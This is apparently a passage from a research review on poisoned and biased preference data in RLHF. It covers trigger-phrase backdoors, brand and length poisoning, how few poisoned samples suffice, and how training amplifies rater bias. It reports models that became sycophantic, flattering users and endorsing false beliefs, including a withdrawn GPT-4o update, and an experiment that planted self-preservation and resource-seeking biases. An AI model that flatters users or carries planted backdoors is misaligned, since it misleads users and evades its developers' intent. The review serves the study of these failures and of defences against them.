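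With 4% of the preference data poisoned, the reward model had already reversed most of its rankings on prompts with the phrase. The policy trained against it still behaved well, so something in the second stage of training must have kept the error from carrying over.

One likely reason is that PPO rewards only what the policy actually writes. If the reference model gives the harmful answer once in a thousand tries and a harmless one otherwise, the formula for the ideal policy makes the two equally likely only when the harmful answer scores about $6.9\beta$ higher. Making the harmful answer common is even harder in actual training, because a policy that never writes it never receives the high score the reward model would have given it.

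The phrase was also rare during PPO because Rando and Tramèr reused the same prompts in both stages. At 1% corruption, only one prompt in a hundred gave the policy a chance to learn the exception. With two passes through the prompts, 3% corruption was enough, though the result was weaker than with 5% and one pass. Confining the errors to murder also lowered the threshold to 3%, but the policy then misbehaved mostly on prompts about murder, whereas the reward model had generalised more widely.

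Another explanation Rando and Tramèr suggest is that RLHF is robust to poisoned labels because it has to work with raters who often disagree. This seems less convincing because the reward model, the part that learns from the raters' labels, failed first.

They conclude that RLHF is "surprisingly robust" to this kind of poisoning. Their surprise is understandable, because earlier work had planted narrower behaviours through supervised training with about 100 examples, while changing the PPO policy took about 2,100 reversed labels, which they thought might be impractical for an attacker. Both sides of the debate can cite the paper. People who trust averaging can point to the policy, which changed only under heavy, deliberate corruption, while people who worry about consistent errors can point to the reward model, which 212 labels were enough to mislead.

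The second reading seems safer when the concern is mistaken raters rather than attackers. An attacker may struggle to supply 2,100 labels, but a mistake shared by many raters isn't limited in that way. The protection is also specific to PPO and doesn't extend to preference training in general. Under best-of-N, a bad ranking does harm if even one of the N responses is bad. For DPO, *SAFER* (2025) cites earlier work in which 0.5% corruption was enough to plant harmful behaviour. Features of the experiment could also have moved the threshold either way. Reusing the prompts and leaving the labels unchecked helped the error take effect. But the responses in HH-RLHF came from other models, so the reward model learned to favour harmful text that these policies might never have written.

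### Favouring a name

An error can also be tied to something in the response, and then no special prompt is needed. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) tried to make a policy mention a particular name, such as Coca-Cola, Pfizer or refugees, favourably or unfavourably. They left the existing labels alone and added new comparisons. In many of these, the preferred reply mentioned the name in the intended tone. Most of these replies closely resembled a good reply from the original data. For example, one gave ordinary advice about wrinkles and then praised Coca-Cola for preventing thirst.

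They added 2,000 comparisons to the roughly 44,000 in the helpfulness half of HH-RLHF, or 4.6%. They also added 3,500 to the roughly 349,000 in the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP), or 1%. SHP takes its preferences from votes on Reddit answers. Combining six names, two tones and two datasets gave 24 cases.

The 3-billion-parameter reward models were still about 72% accurate on the original comparisons. But on HH-RLHF they scored a planted reply above the original winner 88% of the time, compared with 22% for an uncorrupted model. On SHP the figure rose from 65% to 90%. In the training data, planted replies beat only losing replies and replies in the opposite tone, so the models had generalised to a comparison they were never trained on.

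When Baumgärtner and colleagues replaced each name with a similar one, such as Pepsi for Coca-Cola, the HH-RLHF models still scored the planted reply above the original winner 64% of the time. The researchers reasonably take the drop from 88% as evidence that the models were sensitive to the name. But 64% is still far above the uncorrupted model's 22% for the original names, so the error had probably spread to similar subjects.

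The policy, with 11 billion parameters, first learned to imitate the winning replies, including the planted ones. Baumgärtner and colleagues then used a form of best-of-N that changes the policy. In each of three rounds, the policy generated 32 replies to each prompt, the reward model picked one, and the policy trained on the picks. The share of prompts whose top-scoring reply mentioned the name in the intended tone, averaged over the six names, rose as follows.

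| Dataset and tone | After imitation | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, favourable | 10% | 57% | 95% | 100% |
| HH-RLHF, unfavourable | 1% | 5% | 16% | 33% |
| SHP, favourable | 19% | 64% | 70% | 71% |
| SHP, unfavourable | 6% | 11% | 12% | 13% |

In the extreme cases, the policy mentioned the name in answer to nearly every question. The reward model had not learned from the planted comparisons that the name belonged only in certain conversations, so it rewarded the name everywhere.

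Results varied widely around the averages. By Baumgärtner's standard, which requires a rising trend and a final share of at least 10%, 18 of the 24 cases succeeded and six failed. The amount of corruption was the same for every name within a dataset, so something else must explain the difference. How often the policy already mentioned the name seems to be a large part of it. Whenever the policy mentioned the name in more than 5.3% of replies after the imitation stage, the case succeeded. Favourable mentions of Coca-Cola on SHP started at 3.2% and reached only 6.1%, although the reward model scored such replies above the original winners 94% of the time. A low starting rate didn't always prevent success, since favourable mentions of refugees on HH-RLHF rose from 3.1% to 99.7%.

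This fits the explanation that Rando and Tramèr's policies resisted poisoning because a reward model can amplify only what a policy already sometimes writes. The lower starting rate may also explain part of the gap between favourable and unfavourable mentions, although the reward models were also somewhat less corrupted in the unfavourable cases.

The experiment shows less about reward models alone than the final figures suggest, because the planted replies also taught the policy directly during the imitation stage. When an uncorrupted reward model selected from the corrupted policy's replies, it picked few that mentioned the name until most of the candidates did. So the corrupted reward model evidently mattered, but the results don't separate its effect from that of imitating the planted replies.

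### Small shares that tilt a model

In the cases so far, the errors made up all or nearly all of the evidence about some recognisable feature. *RLHFPoison* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) shows that consistent errors can also matter when they are a minority of the evidence. They reversed 5% of the harmlessness labels in a public dataset of about 330,000 comparisons, always in favour of the longer response, and used PPO to train a 7-billion-parameter policy.

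The average answer grew from 63 to 86 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), and the policy gave a longer answer than the uncorrupted policy on 73% of prompts. Safety declined only slightly. The reward model's accuracy in recognising the safer response fell from 69.9% to 69.0%, and the share of answers that a separate model judged harmful rose from 7.4% to 9.9%. Wang and colleagues had chosen which labels to reverse partly to limit the effect on safety. When they instead chose at random from the pairs in which the shorter response had won, answers grew less and 13.7% were judged harmful.

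The wrong labels here were far from a majority. The uncorrupted reward model scored the shorter response higher in 58% of test pairs. If the labels were split the same way, Wang and colleagues reversed only about one in twelve of those favouring the shorter response. After corruption, the reward model still scored the longer response higher in only 50% of pairs, up from 42%. It had stopped penalising length rather than learned a reversed rule for some subject, and PPO turned that modest change into answers that were a third longer.

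A few consistent errors can affect a reward model in two ways. Errors that dominate a small region can reverse the ranking there. Errors that all lean in one direction can also shift the overall weight the model gives a feature, even if they are a minority everywhere. The shift will be largest for features that the other labels provide little information about, such as exclamation marks, which few raters judging harmfulness will have had reason to vote against. In another test, Wang and colleagues reversed 5% of labels in favour of responses with more exclamation marks, and the share of the policy's responses containing them rose from 1.7% to 76%.

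Wang and colleagues also confined the reversals to questions beginning with the word "How". On those questions, the reward model's accuracy at recognising the safer response fell from 71% to 60%, while on others it stayed at 70%. A single accuracy figure for the whole dataset would have hidden most of this drop. The effect on the policy was less confined to "How" questions, since its answers to other questions also grew, from 62 to 71 tokens.

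### Old models and artificial phrases

Later work partly addresses two possible objections to these results: that they came from small models nobody would use today, and that real raters don't attach secret phrases to their mistakes.

The exact trigger phrase seems to matter little. Rando and Tramèr got similar results from reward models with six other phrases. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) reports that in Fu and colleagues' experiments, the poisoned models often responded to variations of the trigger that were absent from their training data. It also reports that the effect grew with the logarithm of the share of data that was corrupted.

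Dutta, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *GREAT*, went further and used a pattern that occurs naturally, an angry tone in violent requests. They corrupted 1% or 10% of the harmlessness comparisons in HH-RLHF, trained Llama-3.1-8B with DPO, and tested it on angry remarks that were not in the training data. With 1% corrupted, the model gave harmful answers to 62 to 72% of violent requests that came with such remarks, depending on which remarks were in the training data. With 10% corrupted, the range was 63 to 86%. The models also gave harmful answers to about a quarter of ordinary test prompts, so their safety training was weak to begin with, but the rate was still much higher for the angry requests. The effect also extended to angry remarks about subjects that the training remarks had not covered. These results are good evidence that a model can learn to recognise a group of requests by a natural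 feature, and not only by an artificial mark.

Dutta and colleagues also tried PPO on two models, with 2 and 3 billion parameters. With 1% of the preference data corrupted, these gave harmful answers to 57% and 66% of violent requests with unfamiliar angry remarks. Rando and Tramèr needed 5% under PPO, so their threshold can't be a general property of PPO. The two experiments used different models, ranges of prompts and measures of harm, and it isn't clear which difference matters most.

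Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, used no trigger. They simulated users who could only approve or disapprove of a model's output, and had some of them approve false claims. After training on 100 such ratings mixed with 10,000 ordinary ones, a model with 7 billion parameters chose the false version of a financial news story 73% of the time in a two-way choice, up from 34%. But when asked open questions, the model mostly returned to its earlier answers. Even with 5,000 corrupted ratings out of 10,000, false claims appeared in only 16% of open answers. The effect was also much weaker under DPO than under their main method, which learns from single ratings rather than pairs.

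By contrast, a careless coding habit appeared in 60% of open-ended solutions with only 200 corrupted ratings. Hillel and colleagues suggest that feedback can more easily strengthen what a model already does than replace what it knows. If so, many moral errors may be easy to teach, because a model can already write an excuse for a debtor and feedback only has to encourage it. But the experiment covered few examples, none of them about morality.

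The most relevant evidence on how much bad data is enough concerns the number of bad examples rather than their share. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, giving larger models proportionally more text. In every model, 250 poisoned documents were enough to make it produce gibberish after a trigger, while 100 were not. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. The same pattern appeared when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-3.5 on example answers that taught the models to comply with harmful requests containing a trigger. Increasing the harmless data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

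Local corruption explains why extra data didn't help. The added examples never showed a correct response to a request with the trigger, so the local corruption rate stayed at 100% however large the dataset became. Hillel and colleagues similarly say of their own results that corrupted ratings on one claim all push the model the same way, while ordinary ratings on other matters push in unrelated directions and so don't cancel them. Defenders of averaging are right that more data can correct an error, but only if the data is about the same kind of case. A few hundred sound comparisons about debts to relatives might correct a mistake about those debts, but ten thousand more about cooking won't.

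Some of the evidence doesn't support a fixed number. Rando and Tramèr thought the share of corrupted data mattered more than the number of corrupted prompts used to train the policy, because two passes through data that was 3% corrupted had less effect than one pass through data that was 5% corrupted. PPO may differ from supervised training because the policy has to discover the bad behaviour for itself. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) cites a theoretical analysis in which an attacker may need to add a large set of comparisons to mislead a model trained on a fixed dataset. The experiments don't contradict that analysis outright, since most of them changed a model's behaviour in one narrow respect.

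Souly's experiments also can't show whether a few consistent errors are enough in preference training, because they involved no preference comparisons. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether behaviour planted early survives realistic safety training, though further training on clean text gradually weakened it in one test.

The models in these preference experiments had at most 13 billion parameters. As of late 2026, no one seems to have published a test that corrupted a known share of a leading commercial model's preference data and then put the model through its full training, with its mix of human raters, AI raters and filters. Larger models might detect a mistaken exception more easily and so learn it from fewer examples, or their existing judgements might be too firm for a few labels to change.

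In the experiments that reversed a ranking, the local corruption rate was at or close to 100%. Human raters are rarely that uniform, and a shared moral mistake would more plausibly produce something like the 60% in the example about relatives. The formula predicts that a model will still learn the wrong answer at that rate, but by a margin of only 0.41. Sound comparisons on related subjects might be enough to overcome that margin, and researchers could test this inexpensively with small models.

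## The view that ordinary rater bias matters most

Researchers planted the errors in the experiments on consistent errors. The third view holds that such errors also arise without planting, because honest raters already share biases and training amplifies them. Suppose the user with the forgotten loan adds that his brother surely wouldn't want the money back, so there is no need to mention it. Many raters may find a reply that agrees with him warmer than one that corrects him, whatever they think about debts. If they favor agreement whenever a user is mistaken, a model trained on their labels will learn that agreeing with people is good.

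### How training enlarges a lean

The mathematics is clearest for sycophancy. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) study how training a policy against a finished reward model changes the policy's behaviour. They consider prompts in which the user reveals a false belief, and label each response as agreeing with the belief ($A=1$) or correcting it ($A=0$).

As before, the ideal policy gives each of the reference model's responses a weight of $e^{r/\beta}$. If $s = 1/\beta$ is the strength of optimisation, the change in how often the policy agrees is exactly

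$$P_s(A=1) - P_{\text{ref}}(A=1) = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{ref}}\big(A,\; e^{s\,r}\big)}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[e^{s\,r}\big]}$$

Covariance measures whether two quantities rise and fall together, here across the responses the reference model would write. Because $A$ is always 0 or 1, the covariance equals $p(1-p)(m_1 - m_0)$, where $p$ is the share of the reference model's responses that agree, and $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the average weights of agreeing and correcting responses. Agreement grows if agreeing responses carry more weight on average than correcting ones. When the reference model nearly always corrects the user, $p(1-p)$ is close to zero, and training has few agreeing responses to amplify.

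When optimisation is weak, $e^{sr}$ is close to $1 + sr$, and the direction of the change depends only on the mean reward gap:

$$\Delta(x) = \mathbb{E}[\,r \mid A=1\,] - \mathbb{E}[\,r \mid A=0\,]$$

If agreeing responses score higher on average than correcting ones, a little optimisation makes the policy more sycophantic.

Shapira and colleagues then trace the gap back to the raters. Only comparisons between an agreeing response $y_1$ and a correcting response $y_0$ tell a reward model which kind to score higher. They summarise these mixed pairs with a bias statistic, the average log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing response:

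$$B(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y_1,\,y_0}\left[\ln\frac{P(y_1 \succ y_0)}{1-P(y_1 \succ y_0)}\right]$$

If the Bradley-Terry model holds and data is unlimited, every score difference equals the log-odds of the raters' preference, so averaging over the mixed pairs gives $\Delta = B$.

Suppose raters prefer agreement with a false belief 60 to 40, and all responses of the same kind get the same score. The reward gap between agreeing and disagreeing is then $\ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41$, and each unit of strength multiplies the policy's odds of agreeing by 1.5. A reference model that agrees 30% of the time changes as follows.

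| Optimisation strength $s$ | Equivalent $\beta$ | Policy agrees |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | – | 30% |
| 1 | 1 | 39% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 49% |
| 5 | 0.2 | 76% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 96% |

Raters favoured agreement in three in five of their judgments, but at strength 5 the policy agrees more often than that. If the reference model agreed only 1% of the time, the policy would agree about 2% of the time at strength 2 and 7% at strength 5.

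Neither more labels from the same raters nor a balanced choice of topics would help. The errors of a rater who is too hard on debtors and one who is too soft on them may cancel out, but raters who prefer agreement will favour whichever answer matches the user's view, harsh or soft. As Shapira and colleagues point out, $B$ can be positive for opposite opinions on the same subject.

Best-of-N follows a similar rule, except that the weight is a power of the response's rank among the reference model's responses. Only the order matters, so a 51 to 49 preference would do as much harm in this example as 60 to 40. Best-of-4 would return an agreeing answer whenever at least one of the four agreed, which is 76% of the time. The effect is weaker in practice because real scores vary within each kind of response.

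The sign of the mean gap can also mislead. Suppose raters prefer nine in ten agreeing responses to a correction 60% of the time, while the tenth also insults the brother and is preferred only 1% of the time. Agreement then wins 54% of mixed pairs, but the mean gap is $-0.09$ because the rare heavy losses outweigh the many narrow wins. Training still increases agreement once the optimisation strength exceeds about 0.1, because it removes the insults and keeps the polite agreement. Shapira and colleagues describe the opposite case, in which strong optimisation favours a few extremely high-scoring corrections.

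The derivation assumes that the policy reaches its ideal form and that the reward model has unlimited data. The Bradley-Terry model doesn't have to fit perfectly, because the gap stays positive if the bias is large compared with the misfit. If every probability lies between 10 and 90%, a 60 to 40 lean is sure to keep the gap positive with an average error of up to about 3.6 percentage points on mixed pairs. The derivation is sound, but it establishes only what a lean would do if raters had one, and data from raters is needed to find out whether they do and how strong it is.

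### What public reward models favour

Shapira and colleagues measured the gap in three public reward models, with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, all trained on human comparisons. They used trivia questions and questions about common misconceptions. In some prompts the user suggested a wrong answer ("I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure"), and in others the user questioned an answer the model had already given. For each prompt they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that gave the correct answer, and compared the average scores of the two sets.

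The reward models scored agreement higher on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. The share was similar across the three models and slightly higher when the user questioned an earlier answer.

The gap also predicted behaviour. Shapira and colleagues split the prompts by the sign of the gap and applied best-of-N to responses from a separate model. As N grew, the selected answers agreed with the user more often on prompts where the gap favoured agreement and less often where it favoured correction. A version of the same model trained with PPO was also more sycophantic than its starting point.

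This is good evidence for the second half of the argument, that optimisation follows the reward model's bias, but weaker evidence that the bias comes from raters. A reward model that scores agreement higher on 35% of prompts scores the truth higher on the other 65%. A small model with no bias towards agreement could produce the same figure if it often failed to distinguish true answers from false ones and otherwise ranked the truth first. Comparing the scores with those for the same answers when the user states no belief would help separate the two explanations.

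The responses may also have differed in style. Shapira and colleagues produced the two kinds of response by giving the generating model different instructions, and they acknowledge that the reward models may partly have rewarded an encouraging tone. A few of the prompts also hardly involve a false belief. In one of their three sample prompts, the user asks for the model's favourite colour and guesses blue.

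### Whether raters prefer agreement

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) give more direct evidence about raters in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They took 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness half of HH-RLHF and had GPT-4 describe how the two responses differed on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's own views. They then fitted a statistical model to predict the raters' choices from these features. It was right on 71.3% of held-out pairs, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same dataset.

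Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the most predictive. But with everything else equal, no feature changed the probability of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. In the worked example, a lean of 56 to 44 would raise agreement from 30% to 41% at strength 2 and to 59% at strength 5.

Even that overstates the case when the user is wrong. The same raters also rewarded truthfulness, so endorsing a false belief would make a reply more appealing for agreeing but less appealing for being untrue. These effects could nearly cancel, leaving a result that varies from prompt to prompt, which would fit the mixed signs that Shapira and colleagues found.

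When Sharma and colleagues optimised responses against the reward model Anthropic used to train Claude 2, they similarly found that some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased. However, best-of-N with this reward model gave less truthful answers than best-of-N with a variant they had prompted to favour truthful answers. In another test, people and reward models usually preferred a truthful correction to a well-written sycophantic reply, but not always.

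Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why a rater might favour agreement. The agreeing reply may feel more supportive, even to a rater who knows the user is wrong, or the rater may share the user's false belief and pick the answer that looks right. The second reason should matter most when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the responses, as in HH-RLHF, because the user's mistake is then the rater's own. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that having different people write prompts and judge responses would yield less sycophantic models, but they don't test this. In a moral case like the loan, a rater who indulges the user knows better and might judge well under different instructions, while a rater who agrees that the debt has lapsed would need persuading.

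Preference comparisons may not be the only cause of sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy in 13 publicly available model versions from different stages of training. Models that had only learned to predict text rarely dropped an answer when the user objected, but every version with later training did. This supports the idea that models learn to give in during later training. But that training begins with imitating example answers, so the result doesn't show that raters' comparisons are the cause.

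### A bias that no rater preferred

A model can also pick up a bias from labels that are entirely correct. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to give two kinds of reply to prompts containing the common phrase "can you". About half the replies were helpful and mentioned AI, whether or not it was relevant. The rest were poor and didn't mention AI.

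They sampled four replies to each of 5,120 prompts, had GPT-4.1 rank them for helpfulness and harmlessness, and paired the best reply with the worst as a preference comparison. In 41% of these comparisons the better reply mentioned AI and the worse one didn't, while the reverse happened in only 0.12%. A survey of human raters gave similar figures, 36% and 1.3%.

When two replies had similar content, GPT-4.1 ranked the one without the word higher 79% of the time. But a reward model trained on its rankings scored the one with the word higher in 77% of such pairs. The labels recorded which reply was better but not why, and the word was easy for the reward model to learn.

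The share of replies that mentioned AI then rose from 0.19 to 1.00 under both PPO and DPO, and from 0.20 to 0.60 under best-of-16. The test prompts were a general sample, so after PPO and DPO the models were mentioning AI well beyond prompts that contained "can you". Judged quality also improved, so a developer who tracked only quality would have thought the training had succeeded.

Hahm and colleagues repeated the best-of-N test with nine other biases, and all nine grew. Three were political (sexism, populism and militarism), three promoted a brand, and three were goals that might serve an AI system whatever its purpose (preserving itself, acquiring resources and improving its own reasoning).

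They had, however, built the link between bias and quality into the starting model, and the effect depended on it. When replies with the word were only slightly better, best-of-16 raised their share from 11% to 33%. When replies with and without the word were about equally good, the share didn't rise. The trigger phrase was unnecessary. With the link present on all prompts, the share rose from 45% to 97%.

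The link can also do harm without a biased reward model. Four public reward models slightly or strongly preferred replies *without* the word when other things were equal, but they still selected more replies containing it because those replies were better. Hahm and colleagues therefore also tested ordinary models with no such link, training them with PPO against reward models that had learned from the biased comparisons. The share of replies mentioning AI rose from 10% to 21% in one model and from 11% to 15% in another. These modest increases are probably the better guide to what biased comparisons do by themselves.

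In another test, they mixed biased comparisons into ordinary HH-RLHF data. These had little effect when they made up 3% of the data, but at 5% they increased the bias about as much as the original biased dataset did. When methods designed to make reward models more robust reduced the bias, they mostly lowered quality too.

The raters correctly judged what they were asked to judge, so strictly speaking this isn't rater bias. By the usual standard the corruption rate was close to zero, which is a problem for the averaging view because there were hardly any mistakes for averaging to correct. As Hahm and colleagues say, it is an open question whether such links arise without anyone building them, but the possibility doesn't seem far-fetched for moral feedback. If a model's kindest replies also tend to be its most agreeable ones, raters who correctly reward kindness will also reward agreement.

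### How firmly raters hold their preferences

The calculations so far assume that a rater's preference exists before anyone asks about it. Wu, whose experiments with flipped labels also appear under the averaging view, tested this assumption with a method from psychology called choice blindness. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF. After some choices, they were shown a response and asked to explain why they had preferred it. In four of the 20 comparisons, the response they had chosen had been secretly swapped for the one they had rejected.

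Participants missed 91% of the 200 swapped choices, and 39 of the 50 people missed all four of theirs. One participant had preferred a response that linked the name "morning star" to the planet Venus, but praised the rejected response, which called Lucifer a planet, as "specific and accurate" when shown it after the swap. Other explanations that participants gave matched the response they had really chosen, so they kept some memory of the choice even when they raised no objection.

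The 91% figure depends partly on the study's design. Participants saw one response at a time, without its original label, so they had to remember an unfamiliar text to notice a swap. The study counted a swap as noticed only if the participant wrote that they had not chosen the displayed response. Criticizing the response didn't count. By a looser standard that included a questionnaire afterwards, 40% of participants showed some awareness that something was wrong.

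The study shows that raters can defend a choice they didn't make, but not that their original choices were wrong, or wrong in the same direction. If weak preferences merely made raters close to indifferent, their labels would resemble random flips, and averaging could correct for them. Wu argues that preferences formed on the spot depend on wording and context and so err systematically, but the experiment didn't measure whether the errors shared a direction. Moral views may also be firmer than opinions about chatbot answers. In an earlier study of moral attitudes that Wu cites, about 67% of reversals went unnoticed.

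*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) distinguishes real attitudes from three other sources of a label: raters who have no preference but answer because the task requires it, preferences formed on the spot from whatever stands out, and measurement faults. On this scheme, genuine disagreement about a debt should count in training, while an answer from someone with no opinion should get little or no weight. The scheme is hard to apply because labels from all four sources look the same in the data.

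Working conditions may also bias raters in the same direction. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that raters who spend long periods on distressing material may come to reward different answers, such as more intensely comforting ones. They propose a way to test this hypothesis but have no measurements yet.

AI judges don't get tired as people do, but they are still suggestible. Wu asked fifteen language models to compare responses and then calmly told them that they had chosen the other one. Nine almost always objected, while the other six accepted the false statement in 4 to 33% of cases. When Wu instead reported the choice correctly but said that the other response was much better, the thirteen models tested properly gave in at a median rate of 91%. These results are better evidence of how models behave in conversation than of how they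 label, because nobody argues with an AI judge during ordinary labelling.

The judge's instructions probably matter more. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) had a language model write grading instructions for 20 values, such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The instructions for social harmony still rewarded responses that avoid corrections even when the user has the facts wrong. They also obtained instructions favouring the opposite of each value. They then trained a 3-billion-parameter model against an AI judge following each set, using GRPO, a relative of PPO that scores each response against others to the same prompt.

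All 20 values led to more inappropriate agreement than their opposites. The rate averaged 39.9% for the values, 36.9% for their opposites, and 37.9% for neutral instructions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had picked these values because they seemed likely to have this effect. Among 20 values chosen at random, some raised the rate and others lowered it. So the effect is real but small, and it depends on which value the judge is told to reward.

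### The GPT-4o update

The best-known case outside the laboratory is an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. OpenAI released it in late April 2025 and began withdrawing it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users and also endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

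The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had each looked useful separately, but together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI also said that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, an earlier and shorter OpenAI post, attributed the problem to too much weight on short-term feedback.

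OpenAI had few warning signs before it released the update. Its automated tests looked good, and users in a small trial liked the new model. Some of the company's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and released the update because of the trial users' approval, a decision it later called wrong.

The episode supports the third view in an important respect, because nobody tampered with anything and sincere approval seems to have helped push the model in a bad direction. The users were judging replies to their own messages, which is where Shapira and colleagues expect the strongest bias. But OpenAI published no figures that separate the effect of the buttons from that of the other changes. A button press also differs from a paid rater's comparison because it is a reaction to a single reply, often about the user's own life. By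 OpenAI's account, the main reward signal was limiting sycophancy, but the company doesn't say how much of that signal came from human comparisons. The case therefore shows only that feedback can teach sycophancy when it carries too much weight.

### Error or tact

Agreeing with the user is often the right response. A user who says he ought to repay his brother is correct, and a rater who prefers the reply that agrees with him has made no mistake. Even when the user is wrong, a gentle correction may be better than a harsh one. Counting every preference for the more agreeable reply as bias would therefore overstate how biased raters are.

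Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta tested how much of the lean remains after making this distinction. They used three sets of human comparisons: HH-RLHF; Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two models' answers to their own questions; and Community Alignment, whose raters come from five countries. They graded the responses on a seven-step scale, from strongly challenging the user's claim to explicitly endorsing it, and had a language model classify each claim, for instance as valid, contested or invalid. The table shows the share of comparisons in which raters preferred the more agreeable response, minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one, in percentage points.

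| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Across all claims, raters lean only weakly toward the more agreeable response, and in most comparisons in Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment the two responses were equally agreeable. Excluding ties, the more agreeable response won about 59% of the time in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, close to the 60% in the worked example. But much of this preference comes from valid claims, where agreeing isn't a fault. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data doesn't support the simple view that raters generally like flattery.

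The last row matters most for moral feedback, and the three datasets differ on it. If ties were as common on invalid moral claims as in each dataset overall, the more agreeable response won about 74% of the remaining comparisons in Chatbot Arena, 53% in HH-RLHF and 46% in Community Alignment. In the worked example, a policy that starts by agreeing 30% of the time would end up agreeing 78%, 35% or 24% of the time, respectively, at strength 2. So the same training could make a model much more sycophantic or slightly less so, depending on whose judgments it learned from.

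In these rough figures, a "more agreeable" response often doesn't endorse the user's claim. A soft challenge ranks as more agreeable than a strong one on the seven-step scale, so a rater who wants the user corrected kindly adds to the apparent lean toward agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also used a stricter measure, counting only responses that failed to challenge a claim that needed it. Preferred responses were only slightly more likely to fail in this way in Chatbot Arena and HH-RLHF, and there was almost no difference in Community Alignment. A preference for tact, or at least for a softer tone, therefore probably explains a good part of the measured lean.

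The figures have other weaknesses. The two responses in Chatbot Arena usually come from different models, and the more agreeable one may have won because it was better written. A language model decided which moral claims were invalid. Its overall judgments of whether a response agreed inappropriately matched a human majority on 92% of test items, but three of the researchers supplied those human labels. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, object more generally that research on sycophancy doesn't examine how people perceive the behaviour, and that sycophancy is hard to distinguish from related concepts. Someone who asked for comfort might judge the same reply very differently from someone who asked for advice.

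A correct label can still teach the wrong lesson. Suppose the user with the forgotten loan gets two replies, one that bluntly calls him dishonest and one that warmly tells him to forget about it. A rater who chooses the warm reply may only want a kinder correction, but neither reply offers one, and the label can't show what the rater wanted. Likewise, Bhattacharjee and colleagues note that when data contains many valid claims, there may be good reasons to reward agreement, but the model may still learn to link agreement with reward in general. Hahm's experiment shows that such a link can be strong enough to change a model's behaviour even when nobody preferred the linked feature for its own sake.

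It is still unknown whether this happens at scale with tact and agreement, because Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined the human labels without training a model on them. Their tests of finished models suggest that the outcome is avoidable. They gave the same prompts to 14 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, xAI and Meta, and the rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%. All of these models were probably trained on some kind of preference data, so developers can evidently produce a model that rarely agrees inappropriately, whatever biases their raters had.

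## How much corruption it takes, and why estimates differ

Published estimates of the share of wrong labels needed to mislead a model range from 0.3% to 50%. A single dataset can produce figures about that far apart, depending on which labels are wrong. Suppose a dataset has 100,000 comparisons, 1,000 of them about debts to relatives, and raters prefer the honest answer three times in four on every subject. If someone reverses 251 of the labels that favour honesty towards relatives, 499 of those 1,000 labels will favour the honest answer and 501 the dishonest one. A model that treats the subject separately will then score the dishonest answer slightly higher, although only 0.25% of the dataset has changed. If the reversals were spread at random across the dataset, more than half of all the labels would have to be reversed to have the same effect.

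Much of the spread in published estimates comes from four differences between studies: whether the wrong labels share a pattern, whether the researchers picked those labels for their influence on training, whether they measured the reward model or the policy, and what they counted as an effect. The 0.3% figure comes from Wu and colleagues, who picked influential labels and checked whether a reward model came to favour one response. *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?* (Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) covers most of the range in one set of experiments. The table lists the main results by the share of labels poisoned.

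| Study | Share corrupted | Shared pattern | Picked for influence | Measured on | Effect counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | 0.3% | One target response | Yes | Reward model | Target outscores the other responses |
| Rando and Tramèr | 0.5% | Trigger | No | Reward model | Harmful response wins most pairs with the trigger |
| Pathmanathan and colleagues | 0.5% | Trigger | Yes | Policy (DPO) | More harmful answers with the trigger |
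| Wu and colleagues | 1% | One target response | Yes | Policy (RLHF) | Policy gives the target response 93% of the time |
| Fu and colleagues | 3% | Trigger and a name | No | Policy (DPO) | Mentions of the name rise by 0.1 to 98 points |
| Pathmanathan and colleagues | 4–5% | Trigger | No | Policy (DPO) | More harmful answers with the trigger |
| Rando and Tramèr | 5% | Trigger | No | Policy (PPO) | More harmful answers with the trigger |
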